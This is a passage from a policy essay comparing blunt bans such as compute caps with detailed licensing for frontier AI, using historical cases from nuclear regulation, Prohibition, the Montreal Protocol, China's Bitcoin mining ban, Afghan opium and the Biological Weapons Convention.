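Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal for AI. The first is that the government can detect a breach of the ban at no cost. An open liquor shop is visible from the road, but a forbidden training run takes place inside a building that may be full of chips for legal purposes. If detecting the run is expensive, the ban loses some or all of its advantage. The second assumption is that the industry does more harm than good when every firm operates. Many people who want AI banned believe this of frontier AI. For someone who thinks the benefits are larger, the same model implies that unenforced rules are better than an enforced ban.

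The model better supports Kokotajlo's guess that companies would find a plain pause harder to capture. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that a clear numerical limit also makes it easier for courts and superiors to check what an inspector has done. An inspector bribed to ignore an oversized training run has to hide the run's size, whereas one bribed to approve a weak safety case can defend the approval as a difference of opinion. Private enforcement might also help, because an engineer who knows that a run went over 10²⁵ FLOP can report it without persuading anyone that the safeguards were inadequate.

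Crude limits also give people a reason to look for ways round them. When Mexico restricted foreign borrowing by its banks, the banks borrowed anyway, through elaborate swap contracts with Western firms. Glaeser and Shleifer do not think this favours more complex rules, since a weak government might enforce those even worse.

Berg and Kim's *Quantity Restrictions with Imperfect Enforcement in an Overused Commons* presents a model in which a tighter limit can make overuse worse. A tighter limit turns more people into violators, so inspectors are less likely to catch any one of them, and more people then take the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares's limit of eight unmonitored H100s could have this problem. Such a low limit is safer than a higher one if people obey it, but fewer people might obey it. An agency that can make 100 inspections a year could visit 20 giant data centres five times each, but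 it would need 20 years to visit 2,000 sites with nine or more chips once.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

A government can punish the people its inspectors catch, but the United States and China have no government above them. An AI agreement between them would therefore last only as long as each expected the other to keep it. Schelling (1980), an economist who studied bargaining and war, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that when rivals cannot talk freely about limits, they tend to settle on outcomes that stand out to both sides, now known as focal points.

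Schelling's main example is poison gas. Japan used it in China during the Second World War, but the powers fighting in Europe largely refrained from using it against each other's troops, and they reached this agreement mostly without negotiating. Schelling doubts that they could have agreed on "some gas" in the same way. They could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only by defending forces, or only in shells, but each version would have raised questions about how much, where and when, while "no gas" was "simple and unambiguous". Similarly, the two sides in Korea could tell atomic weapons from all others, but a limit on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to keep. Schelling concludes that a tacit limit has to differ from the alternatives in kind, because if the difference is only one of degree, neither side can be sure where the other will stop.

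He adds that the limit may have to be unfair to one side, or needlessly inconvenient for both, because no better limit is obvious enough for them to agree on. This partly defends Yudkowsky's willingness to ban harmless biology models along with everything else.

This is a problem for compute caps, which are matters of degree. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while an American framework for controlling AI exports used 10²⁶. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also considers 10²⁴, which it calls the most cautious choice but possibly an unnecessary burden. These thresholds span a factor of a hundred, and none marks a natural boundary. "No new AI chips" or "no new general-purpose models" would be much closer to "no gas", but either would forbid far more than a compute cap does.

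A compute cap might become a focal point for agreement if governments had already written the threshold into law and used it for years. Schelling says that the thirty-eighth parallel seems to have been a powerful focus for a stalemate in Korea. A line of latitude is as arbitrary as a number of operations, but everyone already knew where this one was. Unlike the parallel, though, a compute cap would have to fall as algorithms improved, so negotiators would have to keep agreeing on new numbers.

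Schelling was writing mainly about limits that nobody had formally agreed to. A treaty with inspectors, by contrast, can contain numbers, definitions and exceptions that the parties argue about in advance. He expected obvious limits to have some influence in open negotiations as well, but he did not claim that they would hold. He meant his analysis to show where the parties might agree, and wrote that it gave "no new strong sense of probability". A ban on poison gas also had an advantage that an AI ban lacks, because soldiers know at once when they are attacked with gas.

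### Complicated rules that governments already enforce

One contributor to the 2023 pause debate favoured a conditional pause and did not think the simplicity of a blanket ban was worth much. Under the contributor's plan, developers would stop once a model reached an agreed level in tests of dangerous abilities, for example by completing ten or more tasks from a set that measures whether an AI can copy itself and keep running without human help. They would resume only after producing enough evidence that the danger would not arise. The contributor accepted that a ban is easier to explain to the public and has fewer parts for companies to manipulate, but saw no great advantage in it being easier to implement correctly, because governments routinely write and enforce regulations far more complicated than a conditional pause.

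Governments can enforce complex laws, such as tax codes that run to thousands of pages. But much of tax law is arithmetic on figures that employers and banks report, so it requires little judgement. Banking and aviation rules are fairer comparisons for AI regulation, because officials have to assess things that the companies understand better. They do this well enough that most deposits are safe and most flights land without accident. They also make serious mistakes and correct them afterwards, as when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes had killed 346 people.

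The record therefore shows that governments can run complicated schemes with a tolerable number of failures. With AI, even one serious failure would be too many if, as some people expect, the first would kill everyone. A blunt ban might not prevent every such failure either.

A conditional pause could also have a fairly blunt trigger, because ten completed tasks is a numerical threshold, as 10²⁵ FLOP is. But someone would have to choose the tasks and make sure that the testers got the model's best performance, and a developer that wanted to continue would have little reason to search hard for abilities that would trigger the pause. The contributor thought the leading companies cared at least a bit about safety, and so did not expect them to game such a rule in the short term. Kokotajlo worked at one of those companies and left partly because he had lost that kind of confidence. The decision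 to resume would be harder to reduce to a number, because officials would have to judge the developer's evidence.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "simple", which can describe the text of a law or the work of enforcing it. A duty to make AI systems safe and secure fits in one sentence, but a team of experts might need months to apply it to a single model. A chip registry law might need forty pages to define an AI chip and cover resale, repair and scrap, but a clerk could then enforce most of it with a list of serial numbers. The argument for a blunt ban depends on the law being simple to enforce, which a short text does not guarantee.

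A compute cap can be stated briefly, but enforcing it is harder than it looks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that people disagree about how to measure FLOP for different kinds of system. The paper also suggests that thresholds may be most useful as an initial way to pick out models for further evaluation, because capability depends on more than compute. A threshold used this way is easy to apply mainly because it decides only which models to evaluate, and officials would still have to judge every model above it.

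## Do regulators' mistakes lean towards stopping things?

If officials have to judge AI models one at a time, it matters whether they usually err by approving too much or by refusing too much. Alexander's case for a regulatory pause in *Pause For Thought* rested on the belief that they refuse too much, so even an agency that understood AI poorly would hold it back.

The usual explanation is that officials are blamed more for approving a drug that kills people than for delaying one that would have saved just as many. After a deadly approval, the official will face grieving families, newspapers and a committee of Congress. A delay will probably draw no complaints, because the patients never learn what might have cured them. Officials also seem less likely to become famous for approving a drug quickly than for blocking a harmful one. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, became a national hero in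 1962 for refusing to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad.

Housing is similar. The neighbours who object to a new block of flats in San Francisco already vote there, but many of the people who would move in do not.

Suppose that a project has a probability *p* of doing harm. An official will suffer blame *H* for approving a harmful project and blame *D* for refusing a good one. An official who only wants to avoid blame approves the project when *pH* < (1 − *p*)*D*, which means when

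*p* < *D* / (*H* + *D*)

If a bad approval and a wrongful refusal are equally bad for the public, the public would want officials to approve anything with less than a 50% chance of harm. But if officials get nineteen times as much blame for a bad approval as for a wrongful refusal, they will refuse anything with more than a 5% chance. Officials will approve too much, however, if an applicant can make refusal painful enough to push *D* above *H*.

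### American nuclear power after 1975

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Alexander's main example, took over licensing reactors in January 1975. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* gives yearly figures for how much building went on afterwards.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Full-power licences | Operable reactors at end |
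|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–74 | 143 | 16 | 59 | 41 | 55 |
| 1975–79 | 13 | 43 | 48 | 17 | 69 |
| 1980–84 | 0 | 54 | 0 | 19 | 87 |
| 1985–89 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 28 | 111 |
| 1990–96 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 109 |

The NRC issued 48 construction permits in its first five years and 68 full-power licences by 1996, and the number of operable reactors doubled. But new orders fell from 42 reactors in 1973 to 28 in 1974 and only 4 in 1975, and utilities ordered none after 1978. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of US nuclear power's woes?* points out that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. This collapse began before the NRC opened, so the NRC could not have caused it. An official report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* says that utilities deferred about half of all nuclear projects in the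 second half of 1974 because their finances had worsened and they expected to sell less electricity.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), a study for Congress, explains what had gone wrong. Demand for electricity grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972, fast enough to double in ten years, and most utilities assumed this growth would continue. From 1973 to 1982 demand grew by only 2.6% a year, a rate at which it would take 27 years to double. Utilities were also running out of money. Almost 80% of them had one of the top two bond ratings in 1970, but fewer than a quarter did by the early 1980s.

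High interest rates hurt nuclear plants because a reactor earns nothing while it is under construction. In one of the study's examples, with interest at 12% and inflation at 7%, a plant that takes twelve years to build costs 48% more in real terms than one built overnight. If it takes eight years, the extra cost is 30%. Four years of delay therefore add about 14% to the real cost, far too little to explain why real costs had risen more than fivefold since 1971.

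By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 reactors. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) collected their reasons, often several for one reactor. Lower forecasts of demand contributed to about half of the cancellations, trouble raising money to 44, and changing or uncertain regulation to 37. Utilities never gave regulation as the only reason, though they had some incentive to blame it. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors, also listed demand and finance ahead of a slow and complex regulatory system. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility that had no trouble raising capital, could not justify finishing at least four of its reactors, because it would not need them for a long time.

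Regulation did make reactors much more expensive. Florida Power & Light intended its two units at St. Lucie to be identical, except for new rules and some better management. The second cost about 50% more than the first. Builders had to replace simple pipe supports costing a few hundred dollars with earthquake-proof ones costing many thousands. Construction labour rose from 3.5 hours per kilowatt for a plant started in 1967 to an average of 21.6 for plants due in the early 1980s. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for ten months.

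But costs also varied widely under the same federal rules. Duke Power expected to pay $840 per kilowatt for its McGuire plant, and Long Island Lighting about $3,500 for Shoreham. Duke's experience and higher labour costs in the Northeast explained part of the gap. A later study of fifty years of construction data, described in MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.*, found that safety rules explained some of the excess cost, and that repeating an existing design cost more than building it the first time. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* says it is difficult to separate the effect of regulation from that of bad management and design. It adds that some of the rules were responses to real accidents, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

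Regulators probably made reactors more expensive just when utilities wanted fewer of them. Some of the financial trouble also came from a different set of regulators, the state commissions that decide how much a private utility may charge. A utility that cannot raise its prices will struggle to finance a reactor. The commissions were mainly worried about people's electricity bills.

Companies tried again to build reactors in the 2000s, submitting 18 applications for combined construction and operating licences between 2007 and 2009, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011*. The NRC approved several, but only two reactors licensed this way have reached commercial operation, as the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications* (2026) notes. The owners of two other licensed reactors, in South Carolina, abandoned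 construction in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

In May 2025 President Trump issued *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), which accuses the NRC of guarding Americans against the most remote risks while ignoring the harm its caution caused. The order sets an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, tells the commission to weigh the benefits of nuclear power as well as the dangers, and calls for staff cuts. A year later the NRC (2026) said it had finished five new rules, proposed seven more and completed its fastest licence renewal ever. It also reported approving construction of a commercial reactor for the first time in nearly a decade.

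So a president could push even the standard example of an over-cautious regulator to be less cautious within a year, helped by a law Congress passed in 2024. The order's stated reasons for expanding nuclear power included supplying electricity for artificial intelligence.

### What a licensing system can prove

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a licensing agency, so its history suggests only that a veto can help to stop an industry by making approval slow and expensive. To support a blunt ban over regulation, we would need a case in which a government failed to regulate something in detail and then managed to ban it.

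The nuclear record supports the case for a ban in one respect. Every licensing system bluntly prohibits operating without a licence, and no American company has secretly built a nuclear power station. Officials can enforce that prohibition with very little judgement, at least when the forbidden object is as big as a power station.

Heninger (2023), in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, uses nuclear power to answer the claim that stopping AI would require a global police state or leave humanity with a terrible future. By Heninger's account, the United States built no new nuclear plants from 1978 until 2023, though a footnote admits that these dates are a little unfair because they run from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another. A "regulatory ratchet" of ever tighter rules made new plants uneconomic, while the rest of the economy kept growing. This happened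 without the nuclear war, economic collapse or dictatorship that someone in 1978 might have predicted on hearing of such a long gap. Heninger thinks the same could happen to AI.

Heninger also doubts that research simply moves abroad when one country restricts it, because most innovation in any field happens in a few cities that are hard to copy. During the pandemic, Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. This partly answers Barnett's worry that someone could train a dangerous AI in Switzerland, but the argument is weaker for China, which already has a large AI industry. Heninger also concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely than most other kinds.

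The nuclear example supports Heninger's claim that a society can do without one promising technology and not change much. It is weaker evidence that regulators could stop AI, because a utility that gave up on a reactor could burn coal instead, and needed less new capacity anyway. Companies building frontier AI are under pressure to keep building. Heninger replies that politicians do not know AI will be so valuable, only that "someone is telling them this". That reply was stronger in 2023, when politicians had much less evidence of what AI could do.

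Most of Heninger's historical examples are pauses of about fifty years, and Heninger does not think such pauses happen by default. When a ban on a frightening technology works, it is because people made a concerted effort to get it.

### When regulators approve too much

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. It also agreed that the pilots' manual could leave out the flight-control software that later forced two of the planes into fatal dives. The FDA, another of Alexander's examples of excessive caution, approved the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1995 with a label saying that its slow release was believed to reduce the risk of abuse. The official who oversaw the review later went to work for the manufacturer. Before 2008, bank supervisors saw lenders accumulating bad mortgages and mostly let them continue.

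The blame formula can also explain these cases. Boeing was competing with Airbus, and any delay would have cost Boeing and its airline customers a great deal. People became addicted to OxyContin over several years, and many of those who noticed blamed the addicts or their doctors before they blamed the FDA. A bank supervisor who stopped risky lending in 2005 would have angered banks, house-buyers and politicians to prevent a crash that nobody could yet see.

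An agency's funding can also affect which way its mistakes lean. Before 2008, an American bank could sometimes change its supervisor by changing its type of charter. The Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the institutions it oversaw, so it had a reason to be accommodating. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved under its supervision in 2007. The NRC also charges fees, by the hour, but reactor owners cannot switch to another regulator. Trump complained in his order that the hourly fees reward slow reviews.

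What happens when officials do nothing probably matters even more. A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so a timid or overworked reviewer stops it by default. A bank, by contrast, can keep lending until a supervisor intervenes, so a timid supervisor lets it continue. AI companies are in the bank's position, because in most places they don't need permission to begin a training run. A licensing law would change that, but until one exists, an official who wants to avoid trouble has little reason to stop anybody.

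Regulators also tend to become stricter after a disaster. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying for three days after the second crash, while other countries grounded it, and then took twenty months to clear it to fly again. A serious but limited accident could have the same effect on AI regulators. People who expect the first really bad accident to kill everyone can't count on this, because nobody would be left to blame the official who approved the system.

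Fear of foreign rivals also pushes officials towards approval. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that since 2022 many policymakers have come to believe that dismantling AI safety oversight and winning the AI race will make their countries secure. Abiri thinks this is a mistake and wants stronger rules. But if many policymakers do think this way, an official who delays a frontier model will be accused of helping China, which makes *D* much larger than it is for a San Francisco planner.

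### Strict with some companies, lenient with others

The same agency could be both cautious, as Alexander describes, and captured, as Kokotajlo describes. It might refuse nearly everyone and still approve the few companies with enough money and influence to get through. If the required safety tests cost $20 million per model, they would take up a fifth of the budget of a $100 million project but only 0.2% of a $10 billion one. The agency would look strict because it had stopped dozens of small developers, while the largest companies went ahead.

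This can happen without bribery. An AI agency would need access to unreleased models and people who understand them, and the biggest developers have most of both. They would help design the tests, and some of their employees would move to the agency and back. The FAA relied on Boeing partly for similar reasons.

The phrase "selective pause" comes from the comments under Tabarrok's post. One commenter thought politicians were heading towards a pause that would let a few centralised powers keep developing AI out of public view, a little more slowly. The commenter expected this to end in a totalitarian state and cited the history of nuclear technology as a precedent. Kokotajlo agreed that policy was drifting that way, but thought most people calling for a pause wanted one that would bind the big laboratories. A selective pause is close to useless for someone worried about extinction, because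 it spares the companies most likely to build something dangerous.

People who want less regulation make a similar accusation. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, an open letter in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that lobbyists have spent years pushing for AI laws to capture regulators or suppress open-source models. The letter mainly warns that overregulation will slow AI down, whereas Kokotajlo worries that regulation will fail to slow the companies that matter. Both sides would probably expect the same companies to get the licences.

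A compute cap has an advantage here, because it applies to the largest training runs first, however many lawyers and tests a company can afford. There is little evidence about how capture would work in AI, though. Ngo complained that hardly anyone had written about it. Another participant replied that nearly all the policy people they talked to regularly had thought about how captured regulation could do harm, and Ngo didn't dispute this.

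### Tabarrok's case and the replies

Tabarrok expects an especially bad combination, in which governments restrict AI that threatens organised groups, such as copyright holders and drivers' unions, but race to build AI that strengthens their armies. He thinks they did the same with nuclear technology, holding back power stations while building enough weapons to threaten civilisation. If he is right, officials would be cautious mainly about the useful and fairly harmless kinds of AI.

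Tabarrok also thinks campaigners lose control of the fears they stir up. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman as saying that superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs. At the same hearing, other senators asked about royalties for local news media and for the country singer Garth Brooks. Tabarrok's larger example is the environmental movement of the 1970s, which won powerful laws that now obstruct wind farms and high-speed railways. He sees no reason to expect AI safety campaigners to do better.

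In one reply, David Mathers argued that a government can leave companies alone and still spend heavily on military AI, so fear of military AI is not a reason to leave companies alone. Since companies do much of the basic research, slowing them would probably slow the military too. Mathers also pointed out that an American cabinet secretary had just chosen Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, for a senior post at the government's AI safety institute, which would be odd if governments never cared about such risks.

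Another commenter, tlevin, objected that Tabarrok had shown at most that governments will regulate AI badly by default. To support the claim in his title, that AI regulation is unsafe, he would have to show that laws which backfired are more numerous than laws which worked, or a better guide to AI. The commenter's examples of laws that worked were the Clean Air Act, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts, and the bans on leaded petrol and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Tabarrok answered that even people who campaign for one specific rule lend support to many foolish ones. But as tlevin had argued, other people will push for foolish rules even if those campaigners stay silent.

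Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush*, is sceptical of AI regulation in general but supports targeted rules against catastrophe. He is puzzled that writers who agree with him in principle keep opposing actual bills to create such rules. Their position makes more sense if they expect any real legislature to turn a targeted rule into something worse, but then they should say what sort of law they would trust.

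Two of the four successes tlevin cites are bans on particular substances, which supports the case for blunt rules. The Clean Air Act is the best of the four examples for the case for detailed regulation. It runs to hundreds of pages and depends on federal standards, state plans and individual permits, and emissions of the most common pollutants have fallen by roughly three quarters since 1970. However, officials could measure the pollution and tighten a standard the following decade if it turned out to be too weak, and AI regulators would lack those advantages.

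## How well past bans were enforced

The bans on CFCs and leaded petrol, two of the examples tlevin gave Tabarrok, are among the best examples of simple prohibitions that worked. Alcohol prohibition is the usual counterexample. All three bans were fairly blunt, so something besides their wording must explain why the results differed so much.

### Alcohol in the United States

From 1920 to 1933, the US Constitution banned making, selling or transporting alcoholic drinks. The Conversation's *How Prohibition changed the way Americans drink, 100 years ago* points out that drinking them stayed legal. Congress set the limit at 0.5% alcohol, which any chemist could measure, but made exceptions for medicine and religious services. The federal government started with about 1,500 agents for a country of 106 million people and expected state and local police to do much of the enforcement. Maryland never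 passed an enforcement law, and New York repealed its own in 1923.

Nobody kept records of illegal alcohol sales during Prohibition, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from statistics on drinking-related deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level when the ban began, then rose to 60–70% within several years. It hardly changed when the ban ended, and took roughly another decade to return to its earlier level.

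On these figures, people drank a third less even in late Prohibition than they had before it. But consumption didn't jump after repeal in 1933, as it should have if the law was still holding it down. The Depression may have kept it low, or people may have lost the habit. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. This may be because drinkers didn't care much about price, or because the ban made alcohol more attractive. Miron also suggested that bootleggers could avoid taxes and regulations so cheaply that prices never rose much.

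Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that state bans had hardly any effect on deaths from liver disease. *Did Prohibition Really Work?* argues, on the contrary, that Prohibition kept drinking per head down long after repeal. The disagreement is hard to settle because the measures are indirect. For example, cirrhosis takes years to kill people, and arrests for drunkenness depend on the police as well as the drinkers. Nobody disputes that many Americans kept buying alcohol throughout Prohibition.

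The ban also changed what drinkers bought. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* argues that the biggest cost of selling something illegal is hiding it, which favours whiskey over beer because a bottle of whiskey contains more alcohol. It cites prices collected by the economist Irving Fisher, who supported Prohibition. Beer rose by more than 700%, brandy by 433% and spirits by 270%. These increases are much bigger than Miron's third explanation would suggest, though prices in an illegal market vary a lot between sellers.

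A ban on large training runs would probably have a similar effect. Developers who meant to break it would work on methods that need fewer chips, because smaller runs are easier to hide.

### CFCs

Manufacturers once used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in 1987, rich countries stopped making them first, and *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts* notes that all countries agreed to essentially end production of the two main kinds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, by 2010. Governments report their production to a United Nations office. Rich countries paid much of the cost of converting factories in poor ones.

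Reported production fell to almost nothing. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, so scientists expected some emissions after 2010, but they also expected the amount in the air to fall faster each year. Measurements showed that by 2013 it was falling more slowly. NOAA, the American agency that studies the oceans and atmosphere, describes this in *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature's 18 February 2021* (2021).

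Scientists calculated global CFC emissions from measurements at 13 remote sites. To find the source, they used two stations in East Asia, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When polluted air reached a station, they used wind data to trace where it came from. They traced the emissions mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

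| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world: to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Somebody was probably making new CFC-11, most likely for insulating foam, since leaks from old equipment could not easily explain the rise in emissions. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce CFC-12 alongside it, and eastern China's emissions of those two chemicals rose and fell in a similar pattern to its CFC-11 emissions.

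Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reports that the Chinese government cracked down on the producers after scientists announced the problem in 2018. Emissions were back to their old level the next year. In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,814 measurements from three Chinese stations and found that the country's CFC-12 emissions fell by 72% between 2016 and 2024.

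The Montreal Protocol's ban on CFC-11 has a very good record by the standards of prohibition. World emissions had been above 300,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, and later illegal production added back only a few per cent of what the treaty had removed. But the cheating went on for about five years before anyone reported it publicly. AI progressed from GPT-3, which wrote passable paragraphs, to the agents of 2026 in roughly five or six years.

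The monitoring also had large gaps. Eastern China accounted for only about half of the extra emissions, and nobody has located the rest. NOAA's estimate of the extra CFC-11 that illegal production left in foams and other products around the world ranges from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes. Ma and colleagues could not assign 77% of the world's 2024 CFC-12 emissions to any country.

The Montreal Protocol's exemptions may now do more damage than the cheating did. Companies may still make ozone-damaging chemicals as raw material for other products, on the assumption that about 0.5% escapes. A 2026 study described in the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* estimates that 3.6% escapes, enough to delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production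 pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* found signs that some producers are not reporting everything they make. Yudkowsky would not be surprised that an exemption for a harmless use weakened the treaty.

### Bitcoin mining in China

China's ban on Bitcoin mining is the closest thing yet to a ban on computation. Miners use specialised computers, called rigs, to guess answers to a mathematical puzzle, and they earn new bitcoins when a guess is correct. The network's total guessing speed is its hashrate, measured in exahashes (10¹⁸ guesses) per second. A large mine resembles an AI data centre because both are warehouses with thousands of chips that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat.

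In early 2020 China had about two-thirds of the world's bitcoin mining. In June 2021 the authorities ordered miners to stop, citing financial stability and energy saving. China's share was already declining by then, according to Rauchs (2021) in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*.

China's ban on Bitcoin mining seemed to work completely, but only briefly. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the world's hashrate had dropped to 57 exahashes by 27 June, and that China's measured share was zero in July and August but 22% in September.

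Nobody could have built that many hidden mines in a month. The centre gets its figures from mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings, and the pools infer each miner's location from its internet connection. Many Chinese miners had probably never stopped, but had disguised their location by connecting through foreign servers until, after a couple of months, they decided it was safe to use Chinese ones, which are faster and so slightly more profitable. China's measured share of zero was therefore almost certainly wrong. By January 2022 the measured share was 21%, or about 40 exahashes.

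The rest of the industry moved abroad. Rauchs reported that by the end of August the United States had the largest share of the world's hashrate, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia. Total hashrate had almost fully recovered by December, six months after the ban. Some research suggests the move made Bitcoin worse for the environment.

Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share of global bitcoin mining at 14% late that year, while another firm estimated 15–20%, according to Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. Reuters found miners in Xinjiang, a region with more electricity than it can send elsewhere. A source told Reuters that indebted local governments had built too many data centres. One miner said that new projects were under construction, and few of the people involved seem to have tried hard to hide.

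According to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), the authorities shut down about 400,000 mining rigs in Xinjiang in December 2025. If each used 2.5 kilowatts, together they drew a gigawatt, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces. The electricity company very likely noticed, and officials in Xinjiang probably knew about the mines and found them useful.

Even after these raids, China had 12% of world mining in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 115 exahashes per second, twice the world total at its low point in June 2021, because rigs have improved so much. A government that wants to cap the computation used for an activity has to keep removing machines as new ones get better.

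So one of the world's most powerful police states imposed a very simple ban on an activity that uses huge amounts of electricity, and five years later still had the third-largest share of it. This is bad news for the claim that bluntness makes a ban easy to enforce. But there are three differences between mining and AI training that a supporter of an AI ban could fairly point to:

- A miner can make guesses on one rig in a shed. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so splitting the work among many small sites is much harder.
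- China did not ban the rigs. Canaan, one of the few large manufacturers, told Reuters that making and selling them in China is legal, and China provided 30% of its revenue in 2024, up from 3% in 2022. An AI ban would start with the chips.
- The Chinese government had no urgent need to catch every miner. A few illegal mines do not threaten anyone's life.

The second difference seems the most important. China left the chokepoint unregulated and tried to police what people did with the machines afterwards, which is harder. Its experience is therefore a poor guide to a ban on AI chips, but a fairly good guide to a ban that lets people keep their chips and forbids them to train AI models.

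Other differences make an AI ban harder to enforce than a ban on Bitcoin mining. Every Bitcoin miner has to send its results to a public network, so researchers can measure total mining to within a few per cent, even if they can't tell where it happens. A secret AI training run doesn't have to send anything to anyone. Beijing also gained little from Bitcoin, which helped people move money out of the country.

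### Bans in weaker states

China's government is too capable to test the argument, which is about clumsy governments. A better test would be a state that struggles to collect taxes or provide basic services.

On 7 May 2026, Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on digital mining because its power grid could not cope with demand. Philpot's third-quarter update reports that the country's estimated hashrate still rose by 20% between March and June, from about 5 exahashes to 6. Police raid private miners who draw on the residential supply, and apparently stop some of them, but the state itself does most of the mining, using electricity that the grid cannot carry to customers.

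Ethiopia took a less drastic step in mid-2025, when it stopped giving miners new permits for electricity. Officials have to do little more than refuse applications to enforce this rule. Even so, mining grew from about 17 exahashes in mid-2025 to 27.5 in early 2026, because companies that already had permits finished the sites they had begun. It then fell to 23, and Philpot thinks the freeze has finally capped the industry's growth. If so, a poor country did enforce a simple ban, though it took about a year to work. A ban on new AI data centres would also leave out those already under construction, which could be a large exception because the industry builds so fast.

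Afghanistan's ban on growing opium poppies, which the Taliban announced in April 2022, is probably the most impressive case in a weak state. According to United Nations surveys, which use satellite images, the area under poppies fell 95%, from about 233,000 hectares in 2022 to 10,800 in 2023, and was still around that level in 2025. Opium had been one of the country's main exports, and hundreds of thousands of farmers had depended on it.

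The previous Afghan government had also banned opium. It had foreign advisers, trained police and about $9 billion of American money for fighting the drug trade, but the area planted with poppies more than doubled while it was in power. Some of its officials profited from opium. The Taliban had fewer administrators and much less money, but its leaders wanted the ban to work and were willing to plough up the crops of people with no other income.

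This case supports the argument about bans more than any other here. A poppy field is easy to recognise, nobody can move it indoors on a large scale, and the men with the tractors needed no expertise. But the comparison between the two Afghan governments suggests that a weak state must be ruthless and united to enforce a blunt ban, and many people who distrust government would not want one with those qualities. The Taliban also needed no cooperation from other countries, and traders kept selling opium they had stored.

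### Biological weapons

The bans discussed so far applied mainly to private people. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, applies to governments, and its worst violator was the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons, but it is less blunt than that sounds, because it forbids germs and toxins only when a country has no peaceful reason to hold them in that type and quantity. A vaccine factory is allowed to grow anthrax, for example. An inspector would have to judge what the anthrax was for, but the convention did not provide for inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

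The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time the treaty took effect. Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug organisation, did much of the work and came to employ around 30,000 people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth, but respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

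A huge programme broke the ban for 17 years, and a defector did more than any formal procedure to expose it. Most other members seem to have complied, though many had no biological weapons and little desire for them. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, three years before signing, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons and expected biological weapons to add little.

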